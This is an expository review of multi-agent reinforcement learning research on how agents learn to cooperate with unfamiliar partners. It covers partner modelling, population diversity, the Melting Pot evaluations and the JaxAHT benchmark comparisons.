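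MeLIBA trains an extra network to predict the partner's future actions from the game so far. The network has to summarize the partner as a permanent type and a state that can change, such as the number of swerves an opponent has counted in the game of Chicken. It also estimates how uncertain each part is. The policy receives the estimates and their uncertainty, so it can learn to gather information only while the estimates are uncertain.

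A probe could predict the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's summary, but less accurately from the recurrent agent's memory. In Chicken, where the opponent's rule is easy to work out from its moves, the recurrent agent also learned the best policy. An explicit model seems to help most when rewards give only indirect evidence about the partner.

MeLIBA assumes that the learner can see everything its partner does. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remove that assumption with a method called LIAM. A recurrent encoder turns the learner's own observations and actions into a short description of the partner, z. During training, a second network, the decoder, uses z to reconstruct what the partner is seeing and doing at that moment. Training minimizes the average over the game of

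(error in the partner's reconstructed observation)² − log(probability given to the partner's actual action).

The researchers discard the decoder after training, so the finished agent needs only its own observations. Population play suits this method because the researchers control the training partners and can record everything those partners observe.

In one test, each of two players must go to the landmark of its own colour, but only the other player can see that colour. The players send each other messages whose meaning the learner has to work out. After 10 steps, LIAM identified both its own colour and its partner's current action more than 90% of the time. In one episode, it had concluded by step 7 that it was blue and set off for the blue landmark. After sending more messages and watching how its partner reacted, it turned towards the correct landmark, the red one.

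In all three games tested, LIAM's returns were closer to those of a version that could see the partner's observations and actions than to those of a recurrent agent without a partner model. The method can't work if the partner's actions don't affect what the learner observes.

Both studies tested their agents with the partners used in training, three types for MeLIBA and ten policies per game for LIAM. The results show that an agent can tell familiar partners apart, which is easier than making sense of a new one. Lanctot and colleagues measured part of the difference between familiar and new players in repeated rock-paper-scissors. They trained a network to predict the next move in games among 30 of their 43 programs. It was right 69% of the time in those games and 56% in games among the other 13. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so about 60% of the network's advantage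 over guessing carried over to unfamiliar players.

### When a recurrent agent learns about its partners

An agent with memory may learn to recognise its partners without any extra training task, but only under some conditions. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in Overcooked, rewarding them only for making soup. Before each game, they drew a partner with its own speeds at filling pots and at serving. The agent could tell its partner which of these two jobs to do.

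Across five kitchens, these agents did better with new partners than agents without memory or agents trained with a single partner. They also gave each partner more time on the job it was faster at, which is direct evidence that they used what they had learned about it. Probes decoded the partner's speeds from the agents' memory more accurately as the game went on.

The researchers then trained agents with the same variety of partners but no control over the partner's job. These agents' memory held much less information about the partner's speeds, even less than that of agents trained with a single partner. To store this information, agents therefore needed both varied partners and a decision that depended on who their partner was.

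When the researchers made the learner itself faster, training converged on a policy that ignored the partner. This fits the formula for the benefit of recognition, because an agent that can do most of the work itself gains little from knowing its partner's strengths. When they made the learner slower, it struggled to learn an effective policy at all.

Another experiment replaced the partner halfway through the game with one that had the opposite strengths. The agents moved the new partner to the job it was better at, and soup production rose again. They had practised this in training, where half of the games included a switch at an unpredictable time. Occasional switches in training are a simple way to reward a learner for continuing to track its partner, which a fixed line-up doesn't do.

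Even agents that could see only their own square of the kitchen adapted to partners of varying competence. They delivered 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory.

The partners in the main experiments all used the same two underlying skills and differed only in speed, so the agents never had to recognise a conflicting convention. The researchers also kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen and type of agent, so the results show that partner models can emerge in an ordinary recurrent network, but not how reliably they do.

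### Learning over many games with one partner

An agent could learn about a partner over several games if one is too short. In-context learning makes this possible without changing the network's weights. A sequence model, such as the transformers used in language models, takes a record of recent play as input and uses it to choose the next action.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in the kitchens of OvercookedV2, where each player sees only a five-by-five area. Jing, Li and colleagues trained a separate learner with each of 80 partners and recorded each learner's progress. The partners came from Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi.

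They then trained sequence models on these recordings in two main ways. Algorithm Distillation predicts the learner's next action from its history, in the hope that the model will learn the process of improvement. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer predicts what the fully trained learner would do, given a record of play with the same partner. A third method, adapted from the AMAGO agent, trains on the same data to maximize return.

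The test partners were hand-written programs from four families, ranging from some that contribute little to others that can do the whole job. They usually chose different actions from the training partners in more than half of the sampled situations. Each stayed fixed for 100 games. One track of the benchmark used familiar kitchens, and the other used new kitchens as well as new partners. The table shows average returns.

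| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO variant | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

On average, the trained models did hardly better than an agent acting at random, and in new kitchens they did worse. Returns barely changed between the first 20 games and the last 20. The second track also uses different kitchens from the first, so the difference in results between the tracks doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar layout.

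The averages for familiar kitchens combine uneven results. The first two methods did at least as well as random play in five of the six kitchens. In the sixth, the wide version of Test-Time Protocol, they scored −7.9 and −15.9, while the random agent scored 0. Serving the wrong soup loses points there, and an agent acting at random almost never serves anything.

In four of the six kitchens, the partner largely determined the score. With the most self-sufficient partners, both methods scored 40, but the random agent also scored between 35 and 40, so adapting could add little. With the two least helpful families, both methods scored 0 in all four kitchens. Those zeros are better evidence of failure, because an agent that recognised its partner quickly would also have had a flat curve, but at a higher score.

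Jing and colleagues tried several remedies. Showing the models their partner's actions helped in some kitchens and hurt in others. Larger models did modestly better, and a recurrent version was only slightly better. Scores were somewhat higher with new partners trained by reinforcement learning, but the models still did not improve strongly from game to game, so the unusual test partners were not the only problem.

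The training data may be part of the explanation. The recorded learners improved over millions of steps of practice with one partner, and a model may learn little from such records about how to identify a new partner in a few games. The standard models also processed only 500 steps at a time, about 3% of a recorded history, so their input contained little of the improvement they were supposed to imitate. Extending this to 10,000 steps helped in some cases, but the models still did poorly in the hardest kitchens.

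Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents, in contrast, learned by playing, and earned more reward whenever they used what they knew about the partner. Their partners also differed from one another in much simpler ways, so the two studies don't show whether the way the agents learned or the way their partners varied matters more.

### Partners who are adapting too

A policy that adapts well to fixed partners can fail with a partner that also adapts. In the ten-round left/right game, suppose each player copies the other's last move. If they start on different sides, they swap sides every round and never match.

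Adapting can also make an agent exploitable. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against fixed players. Five randomly drawn numbers set each fixed player's chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

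The models had no information about which kind of opponent they faced. A model trained only against the fixed players learned to identify each one's strategy and switch to the best response during a game. The researchers then froze this model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned to extort it, acting so that the frozen model's best response was to cooperate on unfair terms. When two such extorting models trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

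Models trained with the full mixture also learned to cooperate. Models that were given the opponent's identity at the start of each game ended up defecting, as did models trained only with another learner, although for one of the two algorithms the second comparison also removed some preliminary training. Having to work out the opponent's identity therefore made a large difference in this game. The result may not carry over to common-payoff games, where a partner has nothing to gain from extortion.

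### Training with partners of limited flexibility

Most agents trained on a pool of frozen partners learn to follow whatever convention the partner has chosen, even when the partner could have switched to a better one. Sriraman and colleagues added their partly adaptable partners to prevent this. Their method, ConventionPlay, trains three levels of agents:

1. Self-play produces partners that each follow one fixed convention.
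2. Each adaptable partner trains with fixed partners from at least two of the conventions, but never all of them.
3. The final agent trains with both kinds of partner and does not know which kind it has.

The best policy at the third level is to try a valuable convention first and give way if the partner doesn't follow. The tests used three games in which some conventions score higher than others. In the matching game, players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds. In the rendezvous game, they meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five methods. The table compares the version of ConventionPlay that uses spectral clustering, a standard method, to group similar partners with the best of seven other agents in each column. Scores are percentages of each game's range. A score of 100% is usually out of reach because many partners can't follow the best convention.

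| Game | Fixed partners: best other agent | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best other agent | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay did better with adaptable partners in all three games, with little or no loss in performance with fixed ones. The gap in Task-Relay is so large because the other agents often deadlocked, with each player waiting for the other to choose a method. The researchers created the adaptable test partners in much the same way as the training partners, but ConventionPlay also did better with hand-written partners.

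Sriraman and colleagues describe ConventionPlay's usual loss with fixed partners as between 0% and 5%, but it can be larger. In a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions gave higher rewards than others, ConventionPlay scored 74.3, 7 points (about 9%) below the best alternative.

### What it costs to find out

A learner usually has to give up some reward to gain information about its partner. In the matching game, when the partner was committed to the worst convention, most of the other agents adopted that convention within 1 to 3 rounds, while ConventionPlay kept trying alternatives for 3 to 6. In Chicken, the learner can find out about its opponent without losing reward, because swerving is the right first move against every opponent.

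Suppose a partner's current convention pays v points per round, a better one pays V, and the partner can switch with probability p. The learner spends k rounds of a T-round game trying the better convention, and earns nothing in those rounds. The attempt is worthwhile on average only if

p (V − v)(T − k) > v k.

Assume that the better convention gives twice the reward per round, but trying to switch to it takes four rounds that earn nothing. In a 20-round game, the attempt is worthwhile if more than a quarter of partners can switch. In an eight-round game, it would only match the reward from keeping the current convention, even if every partner could switch. A cautious policy may therefore be best in a short game, even when the learner could eventually identify its partner.

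The learner's estimate of p comes from its training population. An agent trained only with rigid partners will never try to move a partner to a better convention, while one trained with many flexible partners will waste time trying to move rigid ones. The benefit of trying also depends on how long the partner stays flexible. ConventionPlay lost its advantage when Sriraman and colleagues let partners adapt for only a few rounds before repeating their last action, and regained it as they lengthened that period.

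An agent can spread the effort of learning about a partner over many games if it keeps what it has learned. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) represents a partner by a list of things it can or can't do, such as carrying a bulky object. After each task, the method simulates how the team would have behaved under different lists and favours those that best match what happened. It then uses the resulting estimate to plan the next task, which may be different.

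The method needs only a few tasks and no training population, but it needs a known goal and a model of the task that it can simulate. People were harder to interpret than simulated partners because they often didn't follow the plan the method expected. In 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, comparing each person's behaviour with a range of plausible plans gave substantially better estimates than comparing it with one. The researchers worked from recordings, so they did not test whether better estimates lead to better teamwork with people.

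Population play doesn't normally teach an agent to carry knowledge of a partner from one game to the next, because the partner changes after every game. Keeping the same line-up for several games, without clearing the agent's memory between them, would reward it for doing so.

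## Controlled comparisons with unfamiliar teams

The Capture the Flag ablations added re-sampling, skill-based matchmaking and PBT together, so they cannot isolate the effect of re-sampling. A cleaner test varies only the number of agents that train together, then evaluates each agent alongside agents it did not train with. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test in four games. Larger populations produced better agents in two of the games and made no detectable difference in the other two.

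### Populations of 1 to 16 agents

The four games differ in how much the players depend on one another:

- In HarvestPatch, six players collect apples, each for its own reward. Apples grow back faster when more unpicked apples are nearby, and not at all when none are left, so the group does best if everyone shows restraint.
- In Traffic Navigation, eight players travel to separate destinations through narrow passages and lose reward when they collide.
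- In Overcooked, two chefs make tomato soup for a shared reward, and each sees only part of the kitchen.
- Capture the Flag is a simplified two-against-two version on a grid.

The researchers trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents, and also 16 in Capture the Flag. Each population trained on a single level, so its members met varied co-players in a fixed environment. No agent in the original Capture the Flag study trained this way. Before every episode, the program drew players at random with replacement, so an agent could play with itself. In Overcooked, this happened about half the time in a population of two and about an eighth of the time in a population of eight. A population of one is ordinary self-play. The training loop had no step that copied agents or favoured particular pairings.

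To measure how varied each population was, McKee and colleagues introduced expected action variation, which is roughly the chance that two randomly drawn members choose different actions in the same state. The calculation simulates games with each policy and compares the agents' action probabilities by their total variation distance. For agents i and j in state s, this is

½ Σₐ | πᵢ(a | s) − πⱼ(a | s) |.

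If one agent goes left 90% of the time in some state, another goes left 30% of the time, and both otherwise go right, the distance between them is ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. A population scores 0 if all its members act alike and 1 if no two ever choose the same action.

For the cross-play test, the researchers combined agents from two populations on a level that both populations had trained on. The table gives F-statistics, which compare the variation between population sizes with the variation among populations of the same size. F is around 1 if population size makes no difference.

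| Game | Test line-up | Effect of size on variety | Effect of size on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 1 agent with 5 strangers | F = 367.7 | F = 0.06, p = 1.0 |
| Traffic Navigation | 1 agent with 7 strangers | F = 70.5 | F = 0.22, p = 1.0 |
| Overcooked | 1 agent with 1 stranger | F = 126.7 | F = 5.2, p = 0.008 |
| Capture the Flag | 2 agents against 2 strangers | F = 634.6 | Elo rises from 751 to 1145 |

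Larger populations were more varied in every game, although training did not reward agents for being different. In Overcooked, population size accounts for about 17% of the variation in scores, calculated from the published statistics, while chance alone would typically produce about 4%. It accounts for 1% in HarvestPatch and 4% in Traffic Navigation, less than the roughly 16% that chance would typically produce. These two games had only five runs of each population size, which raises the chance figure and means the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

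The largest gain came from adding a second agent to the population. In Capture the Flag, the ratings were 751, 936, 1042, 1123 and 1145 for populations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. On the usual Elo scale, agents from a population of two would beat self-play agents (a population of one) 74% of the time, while agents from a population of 16 would beat those from a population of eight only 53% of the time. McKee and colleagues trained each population until its rewards levelled off, so the larger ones may also have used more games in total.

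Only the Overcooked result involves unfamiliar teammates. In the Capture the Flag test, both members of a team came from the same population, so the ratings measure success against new opponents. They may also reflect greater overall skill, as in the original study.

### Why size mattered in only two games

The populations in HarvestPatch became more varied but performed no better, so a lack of variety in their actions can't explain the null result. More likely, agents trained by self-play already coped well with unfamiliar teams, which left little room for improvement. HarvestPatch resembles the gathering game in which Lanctot and colleagues found that agents lost almost no reward when paired with agents from other training runs. In the short term, an agent earns more by picking greedily, whoever the other agents are.

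In Traffic Navigation, each player has its own destination and gets a new one whenever it arrives, so even copies of one agent must meet in many different positions. Self-play may therefore already teach an agent to avoid collisions with almost anyone, although it could in principle also produce conventions, such as always passing on the right. In Overcooked, a chef's best action depends on what its partner is about to do, and two copies can settle into a routine that a stranger disrupts.

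McKee and colleagues do not test these explanations directly. They do point out that different actions sometimes lead to the same outcome, so expected action variation can rise without any change in strategy.

A different kind of variety among co-players may still help in HarvestPatch, despite the null result for population size. Another experiment gave agents in populations of four an internal reward for keeping a particular balance between their own reward and the group's. Populations whose members aimed for different balances were significantly more varied than ordinary ones (p = 0.0005), while populations whose members all aimed for the same balance were not (p = 0.99). McKee and colleagues note that earlier work found that such mixed populations did better in social dilemmas, including HarvestPatch.

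### A rotation experiment with an uncertain result

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) compared fixed and rotating teammates in a game where two observers spot moving targets for two drones to chase. In the baseline, IPPO, the same four agents, each with its own network, always trained together. In rotating policy training, each of the four seats had a pool of three policies, one each trained with PPO, DQN and A2C, and the program picked one policy for each seat before every episode.

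In each test episode, a policy trained separately with a fourth algorithm, DDQN, took a randomly chosen seat. The table gives the average reward and its standard deviation.

| Training | With training teammates | With a new teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed teammates (IPPO) | 125.1 ± 141.6 | 129.4 ± 153.7 |
| Rotating teammates | 153.4 ± 157.4 | 174.5 ± 180.3 |

With the new teammate, the rotating agents averaged 45 points (35%) more. LeRoy and Kolb conclude from the large, overlapping standard deviations that the difference is not statistically significant and that IPPO matches the more complex method. They may be right about significance, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two methods perform equally well.

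A standard deviation describes how much single episodes vary, whereas the uncertainty in an average also depends on the number of episodes. If each method played n independent test episodes, the standard error of the difference would be

√(180.3² / n + 153.7² / n) ≈ 237 / √n.

LeRoy and Kolb report neither a formal test nor the number of test episodes. With 20 episodes per method, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −59 to 149 points, which is consistent with a large benefit, a moderate harm or no effect. With 500 episodes per method, it would run from about 24 to 66 points and exclude zero, although the standard deviations would overlap just as much.

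To show that the methods are about equal, the researchers would have to set the largest difference they consider negligible and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. For a margin of 10 points, this would take more than 2,000 episodes per method, even if the averages were identical. They would also need several training runs, because episodes with one trained team only measure how good that team is, however many there are.

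Other features of the experiment make it hard to credit the 45 points to rotation. The rotating agents scored 28 points more with teammates from their own training, so part of their lead may come from greater skill. They trained for nine million steps in total, compared with three million for IPPO, though each policy received three million. The new teammate's algorithm is also a close variant of DQN, which had trained some of the rotating agents' partners.

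The clearest finding is that the IPPO agents did no worse with the new teammate than with the old ones. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that agents avoid private conventions because their teammates keep changing as they learn. This explanation can't be true in general, since Lanctot and colleagues' independent learners also faced changing co-players and still did much worse in laser tag with partners from other runs. The observers and drones may have few conventions to disagree about.

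### More levels or more partners

McKee and colleagues also tested whether varied surroundings could replace varied co-players. They trained self-play agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 randomly generated levels and tested them on 100 new ones. In all four games, the performance gap between training levels and new ones shrank significantly as the number of training levels grew, and had nearly disappeared by 1,000.

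The Capture the Flag ratings show how training on several levels affected play with unfamiliar teams. The middle column gives the ratings on a level that all the agents had trained on.

| Training levels | Elo on a shared training level | Elo on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

Agents trained on just one level were the worst players even on that level, perhaps partly because a single large map where rewards are rare is hard to learn to navigate. The 100-level agents had a lead of 641 points, which shows that a self-play agent can become much better against strangers without meeting any new players in training. That lead is larger than the 394 points that separated a population of 16 from self-play, but the two figures come from different tournaments, so they don't prove that levels matter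 more than co-players.

In Overcooked, scores on new levels rose when either chef had trained on more levels. On the shared level, scores were highest for agents trained on 100 or 1,000 levels and lower for those trained on 10,000. In HarvestPatch, the highest rewards went to agents that had trained on one level and joined a group trained on 10,000. Agents with the opposite combination earned the least, so a player there can benefit more from its companions' broad training than from its own.

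Jha and colleagues, whose agents practised in random kitchens, compared the two kinds of variety more directly. In their smallest game, two players start on opposite sides of an open grid. They earn a reward when they stand on different goal squares and lose a point for every step. In a fixed layout, agents trained by self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a stranger who learned the reverse. The researchers trained another self-play agent on starting positions and goals that changed every episode, and excluded the fixed layout from its training. When paired with strangers in that layout, this agent scored 0.931 on a normalized scale where a perfect partner would score about 0.955.

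A harder version has two pairs of goals, and the players must choose the same pair and then different squares within it. The scores again come from play with unfamiliar partners.

| Training | Fixed layout | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, fixed layout | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Partner population, fixed layout | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Self-play, random layouts | 0.404 | 0.446 |

The agent trained on random layouts did best even in the fixed layout, where only the other two had practised. But it scored less than half what it had with one pair of goals. With more ways to solve the task, unfamiliar teammates had more chances to choose incompatible approaches, and training on varied layouts only partly solved this problem. Memory also seems essential to the method, because agents without recurrent networks never achieved a positive reward in the simpler game.

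In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues trained every method for three billion steps. Fictitious Co-Play agents, each trained in one kitchen, scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. Because they had not been prepared for new kitchens, this result is weak evidence of how well they handle new partners. They also scored lower in their original kitchens than agents trained in varied kitchens, which is better evidence that varied surroundings can help an agent play with unfamiliar partners.

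Combining both kinds of variety did not always help. Jha and colleagues trained another agent in random kitchens with a partner that acted partly at random. It scored 28 in the original kitchens, compared with 131 for the agent whose partner was an ordinary copy of itself, and earned about half as much reward in training. The researchers think it needed a larger network and longer training. A partner that acts at random is also a poor substitute for partners with different conventions. The study described earlier that used a frozen population instead found a benefit from combining the two kinds of variety.

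### What human partners preferred

The 80 people in Jha and colleagues' study also rated the agents after each round on seven qualities, such as how well they adapted and how frustrating they were. They rated the agents trained in random kitchens best, even though the agents trained with partly random partners in the test kitchen scored higher. After extra training in the test kitchen, the random-kitchen agents were rated significantly above the agents trained with partly random partners (p < 0.01).

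Jha and colleagues suggest that the random-kitchen agents gave way to people and went along with their plans, even inefficient ones. Score and preference can therefore favour different training methods. The evidence comes from only two kitchens and rounds of 200 steps, so it doesn't show whether people would still prefer the more accommodating partner after many hours.

People rated agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play in a different kitchen from the one they played in as the most frustrating. Training with many partners evidently doesn't make an agent a tolerable teammate if the task is unfamiliar.

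### Strangers in Melting Pot

Most of these tests involve one kind of stranger in each game. Melting Pot, a suite of multiplayer games from DeepMind, tests agents with many kinds. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe the first version, which has 21 games and about 85 tests. Agents may practise in a game as much as their designers like, but they never train with the players used in the tests. The suite combines the trained group with these unfamiliar players in several ways:

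- In resident mode, the trained agents are the majority, and the test is whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and the trained agents have to fit in.
- In universalization mode, copies of one trained agent fill every seat. This reveals agents that depend on others to do a different job.

Fitting in can require agents to give up a preference, as in one visitor-mode test in Allelopathic Harvest, a 16-player game. Players plant berries in three colours, and a colour ripens faster the more of it there is. In the test, four trained agents that prefer red join 12 players that plant green. The trained agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 point for any other, but berries ripen three times as fast in an all-green field as in an evenly mixed one. The all-green field therefore offers them 2.25 times as much reward per step as the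 mixed one, so they should give up red.

Training scores often didn't predict how well agents would do with strangers. Some agents trained to maximize the group's reward did about as well as self-interested ones when playing with the agents they had trained with, but scored close to random in tests of the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is risky. They had met only cooperators in training, so players that didn't cooperate could exploit them. In a chemistry game, one group did well in training and with strangers but poorly in universalization mode, where every player is a copy of the same agent, because some members had specialized.

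These results are more informative about fixed teams than about re-sampling. Leibo and colleagues trained exactly as many agents as the game had seats, and every agent played in every training episode. Each agent therefore always had the same co-players, and only their seats changed.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 tests. It still trained one agent per seat in most games, but trained four or five for some two-player games, so opponents changed between episodes. Even so, agents scored close to random with unfamiliar players in the games based on rock-paper-scissors. The paper didn't compare larger and smaller training groups, so the effect of the extra opponents is unknown.

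In one of the cooking tests, an agent that acted at random beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of its competent partners' way, while they interfered. Jing and colleagues found a similar problem with sequence models in Overcooked. A team can thus score well because one partner is good, and comparing agents with a random player helps reveal this.

Normalized scores can also be misleading. Melting Pot usually assigns 0 to the random agent's score and 1 to the score of an agent trained directly on the test. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents received high normalized scores, although none had learned to cooperate. In some other tests, the agent trained on the test did no better than random, which made the other agents look good.

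### The contest and the number of familiar players

Melting Pot was also the basis of an open competition in 2023. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 held-out tests in four games, with 80 episodes per test. Eight teams beat the best baseline from the 2022 study. Their methods included hand-written rules, reward shaping, cooperative learning algorithms and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning.

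The contest does not show which kind of training works best, because the entries differed in many ways. Its ranking may not even reflect cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to estimate each entry's abilities from its scores and the kinds of cooperation each test seemed to require. The top entries were especially likely to score well where no such cooperation was needed, while some lower-ranked entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. According to the organisers, the winner used strategies hard-coded for the particular games. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a later contest that also used unfamiliar partners, this time to test agents built on language models.

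Contestants did not know in advance how many of their agents would take part in each test. Trivedi and colleagues included this uncertainty because a policy that works for a few players can fail when many adopt it. For example, one player that overuses a shared resource may do little harm, but a whole group doing so can destroy it. A policy can also fail when too few players adopt it, as when a specialist relies on having enough familiar teammates to do the other jobs.

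This is a useful test of robustness, but it changes the number of familiar players while the total stays the same, so it is not quite a test of changed team size. Allelopathic Harvest has 16 players in both this test, where four are trained agents, and another where 14 are.

The original Capture the Flag agents also played in larger teams, where they performed worse than in the pairs they had trained in. But that study didn't compare agents trained with fixed co-players to agents trained with changing ones at the new team size. Re-sampling normally changes who is on a team but not how many players it has, so there is no particular reason to expect it to prepare agents for larger teams. Randomizing the number of players as well would give them that practice.

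### Equal budgets for every method

If training with a population is worthwhile, researchers still have to decide how to build one. Published comparisons are hard to interpret because researchers may train their own method for longer or tune it more carefully than the others. *JaxAHT*, from September 2026, removes much of this imbalance. It compares methods in five tasks: two sizes of Level-Based Foraging, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks.

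The researchers tuned each method separately for each task. They tried 140 combinations of settings for most methods and all 90 available combinations for Fictitious Co-Play. They then chose the combination that did best with validation partners, which appeared in neither training nor the final test. Settings greatly affected the results, so comparing a well-tuned method with a poorly tuned one could easily make the worse method look better.

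In four of the tasks, methods that build the population first used 165 million of their 195 million training steps on partners and the rest on the agent that would play with unfamiliar partners. Methods that train both together had the same total but no fixed split. Coordination Ring, the hardest task, had twice as many steps. Tuning took far more, since 140 trials of 130 million steps each come to 18.2 billion steps for one method in one task.

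The test partners included hand-written programs, agents trained by several algorithms and policies based on human play. Partners differ in how good they are, so *JaxAHT* divides the score with each one by an estimate of the best possible score with that partner:

normalized score = J(π, partner) / J(best response, partner).

An agent that makes 6 points with a partner when 8 were possible scores 0.75, and so does an agent that makes 1.5 with a weak partner when only 2 were possible. Each method had five training runs per task.

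ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest methods overall, and each came first in at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play's success against newer methods suggests that it got too little training or tuning in some earlier comparisons. COLE, which gives more weight to partners that the rest of the population works poorly with, was often the weakest. Its own partners were all trained for high scores, which may have limited their range of conventions.

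Some test partners came from the same algorithms as the competitors' training partners, which could have favoured Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. This can't explain the whole ranking, since BRDiv and L-BRDiv had the same advantage and were not among the strongest, while ROTATE did well without it.

All of these methods train an agent with a population of partners, so the benchmark compares ways of building that population and does not measure the gain over self-play. Methods that first built a fixed population did notably worse in the larger foraging grid than in the smaller one, while methods that trained the partners and the agent together did about equally well in both. Larger games may therefore need larger populations, or partners chosen to target the agent's remaining weaknesses.

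### When partner models help

*JaxAHT* also compared an ordinary recurrent agent with two methods that model the partner explicitly, LIAM and MeLIBA. All three trained for the same number of steps with populations from Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi.

In both foraging tasks, the three methods scored about the same. In small Hanabi, the partner models lowered scores markedly. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than the ordinary agent, and LIAM did better in one of the two kitchens. The researchers attribute this pattern to how much the best response depends on the partner's role. In Overcooked it changes sharply, because if one chef carries onions, the other should deliver plates. In the other games, the ordinary agent may already learn as much about its partner as it needs, and the extra training task can interfere with earning reward.

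This explanation fits Mon-Williams and colleagues' finding that recurrent agents learn about their partners when they must decide who does which job. But Overcooked differs from the other games in more than its roles, and the experiment did not add or remove roles within one game. The experiment supports using a partner model where teammates specialize, but not as a default.

### Generalists that beat specialists

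Agents trained with many partners sometimes outscored specialists. *JaxAHT* suggests that this is because some partners are hard to learn with from scratch, and skills learned with easier partners carry over to the harder ones. If so, a varied population might help even an agent that will only ever have one teammate.

However, the comparison gave the generalists more practice. Each specialist trained for 10 million steps, while the generalists trained for at least 30 million, though only a fraction of those steps could have been with similar partners. With the same amount of training, some specialists might have caught up. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train specialists for as long as the generalists, or start them from a generalist's network and then train them with their one partner.
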